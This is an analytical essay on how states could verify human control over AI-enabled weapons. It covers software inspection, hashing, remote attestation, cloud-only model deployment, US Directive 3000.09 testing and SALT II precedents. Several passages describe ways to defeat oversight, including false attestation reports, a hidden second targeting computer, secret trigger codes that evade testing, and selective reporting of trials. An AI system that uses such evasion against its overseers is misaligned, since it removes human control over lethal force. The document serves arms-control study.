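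*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a paper on records of what AI programs do, compares a flight recorder with a logbook. People trust an aircraft's flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A logbook may be honest, but the crew writes it. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme combines features of both, because outsiders know how the glass box works and can inspect it, but the state's own equipment produces the recording it seals.

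Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. Their main reason is political, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. Altmann also sees political will as the main obstacle, but he thinks checks after an attack could provide adequate certainty. Much of the disagreement is about how much verification states would tolerate, and experiments with glass boxes could not settle that.

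States could try the scheme voluntarily before they agree on a treaty. This may be more likely than a legal requirement, now that the Geneva text no longer includes traceability. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A government accused of an autonomous attack, as Turkey was over the Kargu-2, could then publish a recording and have the intermediary confirm that it dated from the time of the attack. Under a voluntary scheme, the government could also refuse to publish anything.

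## Proposals for checking weapon software without handing over its design

Gubrud and Altmann decided against reading weapon software because armed forces would find it too intrusive and could replace the program once the inspectors had left. To address both problems, Mittelsteadt proposes in *AI Verification* that inspectors read only the software that controls the use of force, then use tools that reveal later changes. He offers his mechanisms as possibilities for engineers to develop, and two of the devices he describes are theoretical.

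### Reading only the part that fires

A drone's software consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing. Mittelsteadt sorts them into two kinds of zone. Inspectors may examine the code and hardware in a "verification zone", but a "quarantine zone" stays closed to them, and they assume that AI may control anything in it. To check that a person decides on the use of force, inspectors would need to examine the firing subsystem but not the fuel management or the operating system, which states guard closely.

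The inspectors trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. They can rule out that AI sent an instruction to fire if it can come only from open code that leads back to a person, but not if it can come from a closed zone. They don't need to know what the closed parts do, as long as those parts cannot send an instruction to fire.

Designers could ensure this by not physically connecting the zones. They could also route every instruction through a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts instructions only from authorised sources. A checkpoint could let navigation software send target coordinates but block any firing command it sends.

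*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a drone whose software runs in separate partitions that can exchange only predefined, monitored messages. The aim is to keep an attacker who exploits a bug in one partition away from the flight controls. This suggests that checkpoints are technically feasible, but the drone's engineers wanted the partitions to be secure, whereas a state that meant to cheat could leave a gap in the ones it built.

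Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too interconnected to separate easily. Checkpoints might also slow a weapon down, and opening code to inspectors creates a cybersecurity risk. He expects states to make the changes gradually, as they develop new weapons.

His example is a drone with a separate subsystem for releasing weapons. But a drone that explodes on impact attacks by steering into its target, so its flight controls, and the camera and tracking software that guide them, are part of the weapon. The verification zone would cover most of the drone, including the parts its owner most wants to keep secret. A checkpoint could instead keep the charge unarmed until an operator sends a command. However, if the operator can send that command at launch, the software may still pick the target afterwards.

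Inspectors tracing instructions on the drone can also follow them only as far as its radio receiver, so they would need to open part of the ground station too. Even if a person there sends the command, AI may have supplied the coordinates. A checkpoint that allows this and requires a person only for the firing permits the arrangement in Kakko's box, where someone presses yes to whatever the machine suggests.

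Mittelsteadt also proposes a quicker first check, in which inspectors look for AI chips in the firing subsystem. In 2021 he expected that within five years inspectors could identify most systems containing AI this way, though he conceded that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Captured Russian weapons have since shown that weapons with similar Nvidia computers can differ greatly in autonomy.

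### What source code, weights and test runs can show

Suppose an inspector reads a weapon's source code, the text its programmers wrote, and finds that the instruction to release a missile runs only if a value called "operator confirmed" is true. She then looks for every place in the program that can set this value. If the only one is the routine that reads the operator's button, the program is designed to fire only after someone presses the button. If a forgotten test routine can also set the value, the program can fire without anyone pressing it. She can determine which is the case, provided that she can see all the code able to change the value and that no bug lets other code overwrite it.

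The weapon runs a compiled program, which is the source code translated into instructions for a processor. Inspectors could compile the source themselves and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the program in the weapon. This works only if the build is reproducible byte for byte, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to a security technology for processors. A different timestamp in the file is enough to change the hash. Inspectors could also study the compiled program directly, but this is slower because compiling removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to variables and functions.

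A target recogniser is harder to read because its behaviour depends mostly on weights, numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A toy recogniser with two weights is still easy to understand. It multiplies a vehicle's length in metres by 0.5 and its engine temperature in degrees by 0.02, adds the results, and reports a military lorry if the total is above 5. A seven-metre lorry with an engine at 90 degrees scores 5.3. A twelve-metre bus with an engine at 80 degrees scores 7.6, so anyone who reads the two weights can see that it would mistake buses for military lorries.

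A real image recogniser has millions of weights that act on the pixels of a picture, and usually no single weight represents length or heat. An inspector who had all the weights could calculate the recogniser's answer for any picture, but she would need a picture of a bus to find out what it does with buses. Mittelsteadt writes that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher some software produced by machine learning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen.

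Inspectors could also run the system on test inputs without seeing any code. This shows how it behaves in the cases they try, and with enough cases they can measure its performance. Such testing is a poor way to find a hidden function. If a drone switched to searching for targets only after receiving a secret 64-bit code, trying all 18 billion billion or so possible codes at a million a second would take almost 600,000 years. Someone reading the source code might notice the instruction that checks for the secret code.

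The recogniser's weights would be the worst thing for the weapon's owner to disclose. A rival would gain a working copy of the recogniser and could use it to design camouflage, while inspectors would learn little that they could not learn from supervised tests. The code between the operator's button and the trigger is more promising to disclose, because inspectors can use it to answer a precise question and it need not contain much that is secret.

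If inspectors establish that a weapon cannot attack without a person's command, they also know that a person commanded any attack it made with the same software and equipment.

### Noticing changes after an inspection

Mittelsteadt's simplest safeguard against later changes is a hash of the inspected code. Inspectors keep this hash and compare it with a new one at their next visit. He also imagines a device on the weapon that computes the hash from time to time and broadcasts it to an observer. But a changed hash does not show whether the owner has fixed a bug or added a search function, so every update would require another inspection. Armies that update their drones every few weeks would find this hard to accept.

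A hash would be even less useful for the example drone with three settings. Switching it from tracking to search changes none of its code, so the hash stays the same. A new list of targets would also leave the hash unchanged if the list were in a separate mission file. Including mission files in the hash would reveal a new list, but the hash would then change whenever the mission did. Hashing is therefore most useful for a weapon that inspectors have found to contain no search function.

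Mittelsteadt's second technique is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but people cannot follow it. Inspectors would keep a copy of the scrambled program and compare it with the one they find later. He cites a DARPA estimate that the best methods of the time took about a day to crack, and he concedes that a working copy could reveal a weapon's functions and vulnerabilities. Unlike hashing, obfuscation would not let a cheat exploit two programs with the same hash, but he calls that danger immensely improbable, so the benefit seems too small to justify the extra exposure.

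The third technique uses Van Eck radiation, the electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off as they process code. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns and alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones, without access to the code. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. He concludes that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

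That conclusion also depends on how often the sensor raises a false alarm. If 5,000 drones each carried a sensor that made one check a day, and 0.1 per cent of checks produced a false alarm, inspectors would have to investigate five false alarms a day. A drone at the front would encounter most of the things that Mittelsteadt concedes can alter the radiation: worn circuits, power lines, radar jamming and the varied data that a learning system processes.

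Both sides would also have to trust the sensor or hashing device. The weapon's owner may suspect that the inspectors are using it to spy, while the inspectors may suspect the owner of tampering with it. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the US-Russian treaty New START let the host country partly take apart the inspectors' equipment and store it between uses. Proving afterwards that such equipment is still genuine remains an open problem. It would be even harder to prove this for a device that stays on an enemy's drone for months.

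### A processor that reports its own program

An owner could cheat by running one program and reporting the hash of another. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this by having protected hardware produce the report. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) describes a version for very small processors.

1. The inspector sends the device a new random number.
2. A protected part of the device computes a code from the program in its memory and the random number, using a secret key that the rest of the software cannot read.
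3. The inspector checks that the code is genuine and matches the approved program.

The random number stops the device from reusing an old answer. Researchers have adapted the method to drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol for swarms in which each drone checks its software against a known-good version.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is acceptable. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". Someone must already have inspected the program with that hash, so attestation could later confirm that the same program was loaded, but it could not replace the inspection. The AMD technology they describe also measures only what the processor loads at the start. If a drone loaded its target recogniser from a disk afterwards, the attestation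 report would be the same whichever recogniser it used.

AMD designed the technology for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre. It protects them from the operator's software, but it assumes that whoever holds the machine will not physically attack the chip. That assumption is unsafe in arms control, where the state under suspicion holds the machine. Asad and colleagues cite practical attacks on such systems through the computer's memory. They also report that researchers extracted the secret behind an early processor's signing keys, which would have let them forge reports. Inspectors would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in the country they are inspecting.

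A report from one processor also doesn't show what else is on board. An owner could add a second computer that chooses targets and sends the flight controls the same signals an operator would send. The approved program would still be running, and the attestation would be correct. The treaty could require operators' commands to be digitally signed, but the owner has the signing keys and could put them on the second computer. Inspectors might have to open the drone to find that computer.

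Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many ideal methods are not yet feasible but that on-site inspectors can often take their place. On-site inspection helps less with weapons, because an army can move thousands of drones or hide some of them. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that even with such inspections it would be difficult to confirm that a weapon uses a particular model, because software is so easy to modify.

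### Keeping an AI model in the cloud

A supplier can also limit what a customer does with software by never handing over a copy. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed to provide AI models for the US Department of Defense's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the department, describes the deployment as "cloud-only". The models run in data centres behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, not on "edge devices" (computers at the point of use, such as those on a drone).

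Under the contract language on that page, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says its architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances are also involved, and the company could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

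OpenAI has an advantage over an arms inspector because it runs the software itself and does not have to ask the customer which version is in use. The limit also has a clear effect on a drone that loses its link, because the drone can no longer consult the model, but it has much less effect on one that stays connected.

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require its models to run on edge devices. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, reports that Anthropic had already rejected a cloud-only limit in its own talks with the Pentagon. Anthropic reasoned that networks can connect drones on the battlefield to cloud data centres, which makes the boundary between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026)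 also notes that cloud networks could run automated decision systems, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

Anthropic has the better argument here. A model in a data centre could receive a drone's video, pick out a parked lorry and send back its position for the drone to attack. No person would have chosen the lorry, even though the drone contained no AI model.

OpenAI would then have to detect the misuse from the requests it receives. A request to mark every lorry in a picture may look the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a drone. In its national security principles, published in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments.

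Another project shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model helps choose targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones but would have no authority over targeting. However, an order such as "clear the road" leaves much more for whatever software interprets it to decide than "hit the lorry at the crossroads" does.

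The contract's wording is also weak. It forbids directing autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control, and US policy does not require a person to control a weapon manually. OpenAI's principles also say that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target and limits on time and area. A drone that searches for lorries within such limits might meet this standard. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published with the principles, repeats that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons and calls the two positions consistent.

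Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, warns of systems in which a person is in the loop "in name only", and cites Lavender as an example. Keeping the model in the cloud does not prevent this, and the cloud-only limit does not cover models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says the company cannot revoke access to such models once it has released them.

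Outsiders cannot be sure of the contract's full wording. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that answer. To find out whether the models help choose targets, an outsider would also need records of the requests made to them, and any such records are probably classified.

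## Testing and legal review under US Directive 3000.09

A government can find out far more about its own weapons than any outsider can. It can read the software, fly the weapon hundreds of times and question the operators. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, lists what American officials should check. The policy is public, but the results of the checks on particular weapons are not.

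### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of the directive, replaced one from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who decides where and for how long a drone may search might therefore meet the standard without choosing its target.

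Under the directive's testing rules, testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do. The armed services must certify that they have trained the operators to exercise judgement.

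The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them.

Many autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the normal approval process. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

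This review is not required for weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator, or for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

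A weapon qualifies for the exemption for human-selected targets if its owner does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. The example drone with three settings would need a senior review if the Pentagon planned to use its search setting. If the Pentagon planned to use only steering and tracking, the directive's flow chart appears to exempt the drone from that review, even with the search software on board. The Geneva text, by contrast, covers whatever a weapon can do.

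Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operator makes the final decision to attack. An enemy who captured one might discover that capability, but would not find the procedure that leaves the decision to the operator.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate sections on testing and legal review, so those duties formally still apply.

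### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but criticises earlier administrations for slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy". As of early December, no revised directive appears to have been published. Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

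Other policies have changed in the meantime. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster approval of anti-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memo requires approvers to reuse earlier test results from other parts of the government and to issue interim approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk.

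The Pentagon is also preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. This office approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the tests were realistic. With far fewer staff, it would have to examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely.

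The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October on a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since proper testing should find some. The division that helps staff apply the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

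### Bills that would turn the policy into law

A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, but only Congress could change its rules if they were written into a statute. On 8 June Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which copies much of the directive but is stricter on several points that matter for checking human control.

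| Subject | 2023 directive | S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with human-selected targets that skip the senior review | Those with no mode *intended* to be autonomous | Those with no *capability* to work autonomously |
| Records | Auditable technology; data collection after the first operational tests | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail to review an attack |
| Lost link | No specific rule | An uncrewed weapon must not attack targets that no operator has selected |
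| Operators | Training and certification | The same, and tests "may" examine whether they have time to judge and can reject advice |
| Weapons in use that break the rules | No specific rule | The Pentagon must stop using them and send Congress a plan |

The rule on lost links is ambiguous because it mentions "general classes" of target that an operator has not previously selected, as well as individual targets and groups. The Pentagon might argue that an operator who selected "army lorries" before launch had met the requirement, although the drone would then choose the individual lorry. The bill also exempts from most of its requirements any system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so software like Lavender might escape the record-keeping duty. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a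 weapon system.

Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which finished its own draft of the annual defence bill two days later. Liang reports that the draft mostly follows a different proposal, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would write the directive's review process into law, require records of target selection and create a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's provisions.

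### The separate duty of legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The British organisation Article 36 is named after this provision. The duty binds the more than 170 parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey are not parties.

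The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding. Gerald Mako's article *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls this process "Article 36-equivalent".

In a legal review, lawyers assess whether the law would forbid the weapon or some of its uses, which is different from checking human control. A weapon can pass even though soldiers could use it unlawfully, as they could a rifle. The lawyers might allow a drone that searches for targets to be used against warships on the open sea but not against vehicles in a town. An outsider who knew only that the drone had passed would not know about that condition.

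Lawyers also depend on engineers for evidence. Mako notes that the software in older weapons usually stayed the same after deployment, whereas software that learns requires much more testing before a reviewer can predict its behaviour. Suppliers' trade secrets limit how closely the government can examine some programs, so even the state that owns a weapon may lack full access to it. Under Hegseth's memo, legal reviews of anti-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the required information arrives. That may be enough for a simple jammer with extensive test records, but hardly for a new system that picks its own targets in a crowded city.

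Article 36 does not require states to disclose their reviews to anyone. Some governments have described their procedures, but findings on a particular weapon rarely become public. The Pentagon says just as little about the directive's senior reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

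### What testers can learn that observers cannot

Observers on a battlefield see a drone's attacks but rarely know how many buses it correctly ignored, so they cannot calculate how often it mistakes a bus for an army lorry. Testers can send 300 buses past the drone and count the errors, then repeat the test with ambulances, tractors and lorries under camouflage nets to get a separate error rate for each.

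Testers can also cut the radio link at any time. In the example drone's steering setting, they would check that it breaks off the attack when the link is cut. In the tracking setting, they would cut the link before the operator marks a lorry, just afterwards and during the dive. If the drone attacks a lorry that nobody marked, it has selected a target by itself. An observer in a war rarely knows exactly when the link failed or what the operator had marked by then.

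An abort command is another example. Suppose a drone dives at 30 metres per second and needs 1.5 seconds to receive the command and turn away. The command is then useless within the last 45 metres. Testers can measure this distance and tell operators. In a war, a successful abort leaves no crater or wreckage, so outsiders would probably never learn of it.

Tests of operators may be the most valuable, because a weapon's behaviour reveals little about the operator's judgement. Testers could ask operators to predict what the drone will do in a given situation, then run it and compare. They could also mix false targets into the drone's recommendations and count how many each operator rejects. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had never practised recognising false alarms, and such a test might have exposed the problem before the war.

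Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Testers could easily confirm that a weapon waits five seconds, but they would find it harder to establish whether the operator uses that time to think. Operators may also be more careful in a test than they would be ten nights into a campaign.

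Even thorough tests cannot show which setting an operator chose in a particular attack.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a drone passes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred yet. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

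(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value of *p* is the 95 per cent upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 |

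Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 per cent. One failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound applies to the mixture of targets in the test. If the 300 trials covered ten types of vehicle, with 30 trials each, the bound for any one type would be 9.5 per cent. A drone that mistakes one ambulance in twenty for a military vehicle would have about a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30 ambulance trials. The testers would need about 3,000 trials in all to lower the bound for each type to 1 per cent.

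The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred flights past the same parked bus on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever helps the drone recognise the bus on the first flight helps it on all the others. In tests of people, judgements by the same operator may not be independent either. If ten operators each judge 20 false targets, one badly trained operator may get all 20 wrong.

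An outsider also has reason for caution because the state may report only its best results. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a series of 300 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. But if the state runs 20 such series, the chance that at least one shows no failures rises to about 64 per cent. The state could then publish that series and withhold the other 19. This would be harder if the state had to lodge a hash of its test plan with an outside body beforehand and later account for every trial in the plan.

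### Why a good result may not last

The upper bound is valid only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose the drone errs in 1 per cent of attacks on dry roads and 10 per cent in snow. If the testers used only dry roads, they would report 1 per cent. In a war where a fifth of attacks took place in snow, the error rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the similar example of a program that learned from aerial pictures of Houston and would do badly in Russia or Germany. The program might still assign high confidence to its answers, so its operators would get no warning.

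The statistical bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the drone will meet, but an enemy, unlike snow, will try to fool the drone. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern that makes the drone attack an empty shed can put that pattern on every shed in the district. The failure rate could then approach 100 per cent, even if the drone had passed 3,000 ordinary trials. S. 4697 would require guidance on tests in which a team deliberately tries to deceive the weapon. These tests are useful, but they cover only the tricks that the team thinks of.

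Earlier test results probably still apply after a software update that changes only the colour of a menu. But if engineers retrain the program that recognises targets, the new version may fail on pictures that the old one handled well. The directive requires new tests after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from those already approved. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. This helps an army correct mistakes, but each correction may make some earlier test results obsolete.

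Repeating 300 test flights of 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, which is impractical for an army that updates its drones every week. Computer simulations are much faster, but an error in the simulation can hide the same error in the weapon. The software on an aircraft can even change during a flight. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs in one three-hour flight, according to Mako. Test results for one of these programs would be little evidence about the other two.

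Some manufacturers add a separate program that monitors the autonomy software and intervenes if it leaves tested limits. If this monitor is simple and stays the same, testers do not have to fully retest it after every update to the autonomy software. The monitor could reliably stop a drone from leaving its assigned area, but it could not stop the drone from mistaking a bus for a lorry unless it could recognise buses better than the autonomy software does.

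### Would national review reassure an enemy?

Governments that consider national review sufficient can make a reasonable case. They have the test data, know their weapons and can punish officers who misuse them. No army wants a drone that attacks its own troops. Publishing the test results could also lead to deaths, because an enemy who learned that a drone fails in snow would move its lorries when it snowed. The United States argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. On this view, intrusive outside checks could delay weapons that would save lives.

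An army's self-interest does more to ensure that its weapons are reliable than that humans control them. It has a strong motive to find out whether its drone attacks friendly tanks, but a weaker one to make an operator look carefully at each enemy lorry, particularly if the delay lets some escape. Errors that hurt only civilians on the other side also do the army less harm.

Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and it wants a treaty that would also bind other countries. Even a scrupulous national review does little to reassure an adversary who cannot see it. The US government can change the directive on its own, the president has ordered a revision, and a deputy secretary can waive the senior review, so a Russian or Chinese planner would be unwise to assume that the published version describes how American weapons will work in a war. American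 planners also have little reason to trust an unpublished Russian review.

### What a state could show outsiders

Publishing procedures is the easiest disclosure for a state to make. The United States, a major military power, has done so with the directive, and outsiders can criticise its exemptions because they can read them. A state could also publish how many weapons it had reviewed, approved, rejected and exempted through waivers. These numbers would reveal almost nothing about how any weapon works, but outsiders could press a state that had granted 40 waivers and rejected no weapons to explain why.

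The Pentagon already has to give Congress part of this information. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also notify Congress of any waiver. Legislators can question the Pentagon about these reports, but foreign governments have no right to see them.

Summary test results would be more informative. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that suppliers complete a standard "model card" before they win a contract, listing the tests they performed, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. The card is meant for American officials, but a state could give other governments a shortened version, disclosing, for instance, that a drone had made no errors in 300 trials with buses, but not which camouflage defeats it. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from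 a claim that the drone is "99 per cent accurate" without knowing the number of trials, the types of target, the general conditions and the software version.

Observed trials would provide the strongest evidence short of raw data. Foreign observers could agree with the owner on 100 situations and draw 30 by lot on the morning of the test. They might watch how the drone responds to passing buses, a lost link and an abort command, and how operators handle false recommendations. The draw would make it hard for the owner to prepare only for the situations being tested.

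Thirty trials without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. The owner might also bring a specially prepared drone, so the observers would want to choose one from a depot and record a hash of its software. An adversary watching the trials would learn something about the drone's speed, sensors and weaknesses. Allies or a neutral laboratory could observe instead, which would protect more secrets, but the adversary would then have to trust them.

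## How earlier arms treaties dealt with differences that could not be seen

Observed trials require an owner willing to admit observers. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit each other's nuclear forces without admitting inspectors, relying mainly on satellites. Some of the aircraft they wanted to limit looked almost the same from above as others they did not. A bomber, for example, can share its airframe with a tanker that refuels other aircraft.

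### The SALT II rule on bombers

SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in June 1979, capped each side's strategic weapons, mainly missile launchers and heavy bombers, at 2,400, and the cap was to fall to 2,250 in 1981. Every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted, whatever its owner used it for, unless it had "functionally related observable differences". The treaty text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), defines these as observable features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The other side had to be able to verify them with its own satellites and similar means.

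A red stripe on a tanker would be observable, but it would not stop the aircraft from dropping bombs. A permanently sealed bomb bay would be a functional difference. The treaty applied the rule to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give them differences showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job.

The negotiators did not insist on this in every case. They exempted the Tu-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft, by agreeing that it was a different type from the bombers. For existing heavy bombers, they also accepted any external difference between those that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that did not. The United States marked its converted B-52Gs with "strakelets", small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage.

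GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) questioned a plan to spend $35 million on strakelets for the B-52H, which already looked different because of its larger engines. The auditors suggested that a special marking might be enough. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, the B-52Hs never got the strakelets. Strakelets helped satellites identify the declared missile carriers, but did not prove that the other B-52s could not carry the missiles.

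Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Could a drone have such a difference?

To escape a ban on autonomous weapons under a rule like this, a drone would need a visible feature showing that it cannot choose its own targets. The example drone with three settings has no such feature. A manufacturer could build a version without a processor able to recognise targets, but only someone who opened the drone would know. A spool of optical fibre is easier to see, but it shows only that a person can steer the drone, and software may be able to steer it too. A satellite also can't keep track of vast numbers of drones small enough to carry by hand, as it can with 31 tankers on airfields.

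States could instead agree on a mark for remotely operated drones, like the strakelets. Installing search software would not change the mark, so the mark alone would not prove that a drone had no such software. It might still make captured drones more useful as evidence, because search software in a marked drone would mean its owner had made a false declaration, even if no one had used the software.

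SALT II's counting rules may be a better model. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as having them, even one that carried a single warhead, so nobody had to look inside the nose cone. Similarly, once a cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres, all missiles of its type counted as long-range.

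A treaty on autonomous weapons could count every drone of a model as autonomous once anyone had seen one search for its own target or found search software in one. All V2Us would then count, including the early ones with modems. But an army can test search software in a computer simulation, and it could give a drone a new model name after each update. Long-range missile tests, by contrast, are hard to hide, and both sides had promised not to conceal them or encrypt test data in ways that impeded verification.

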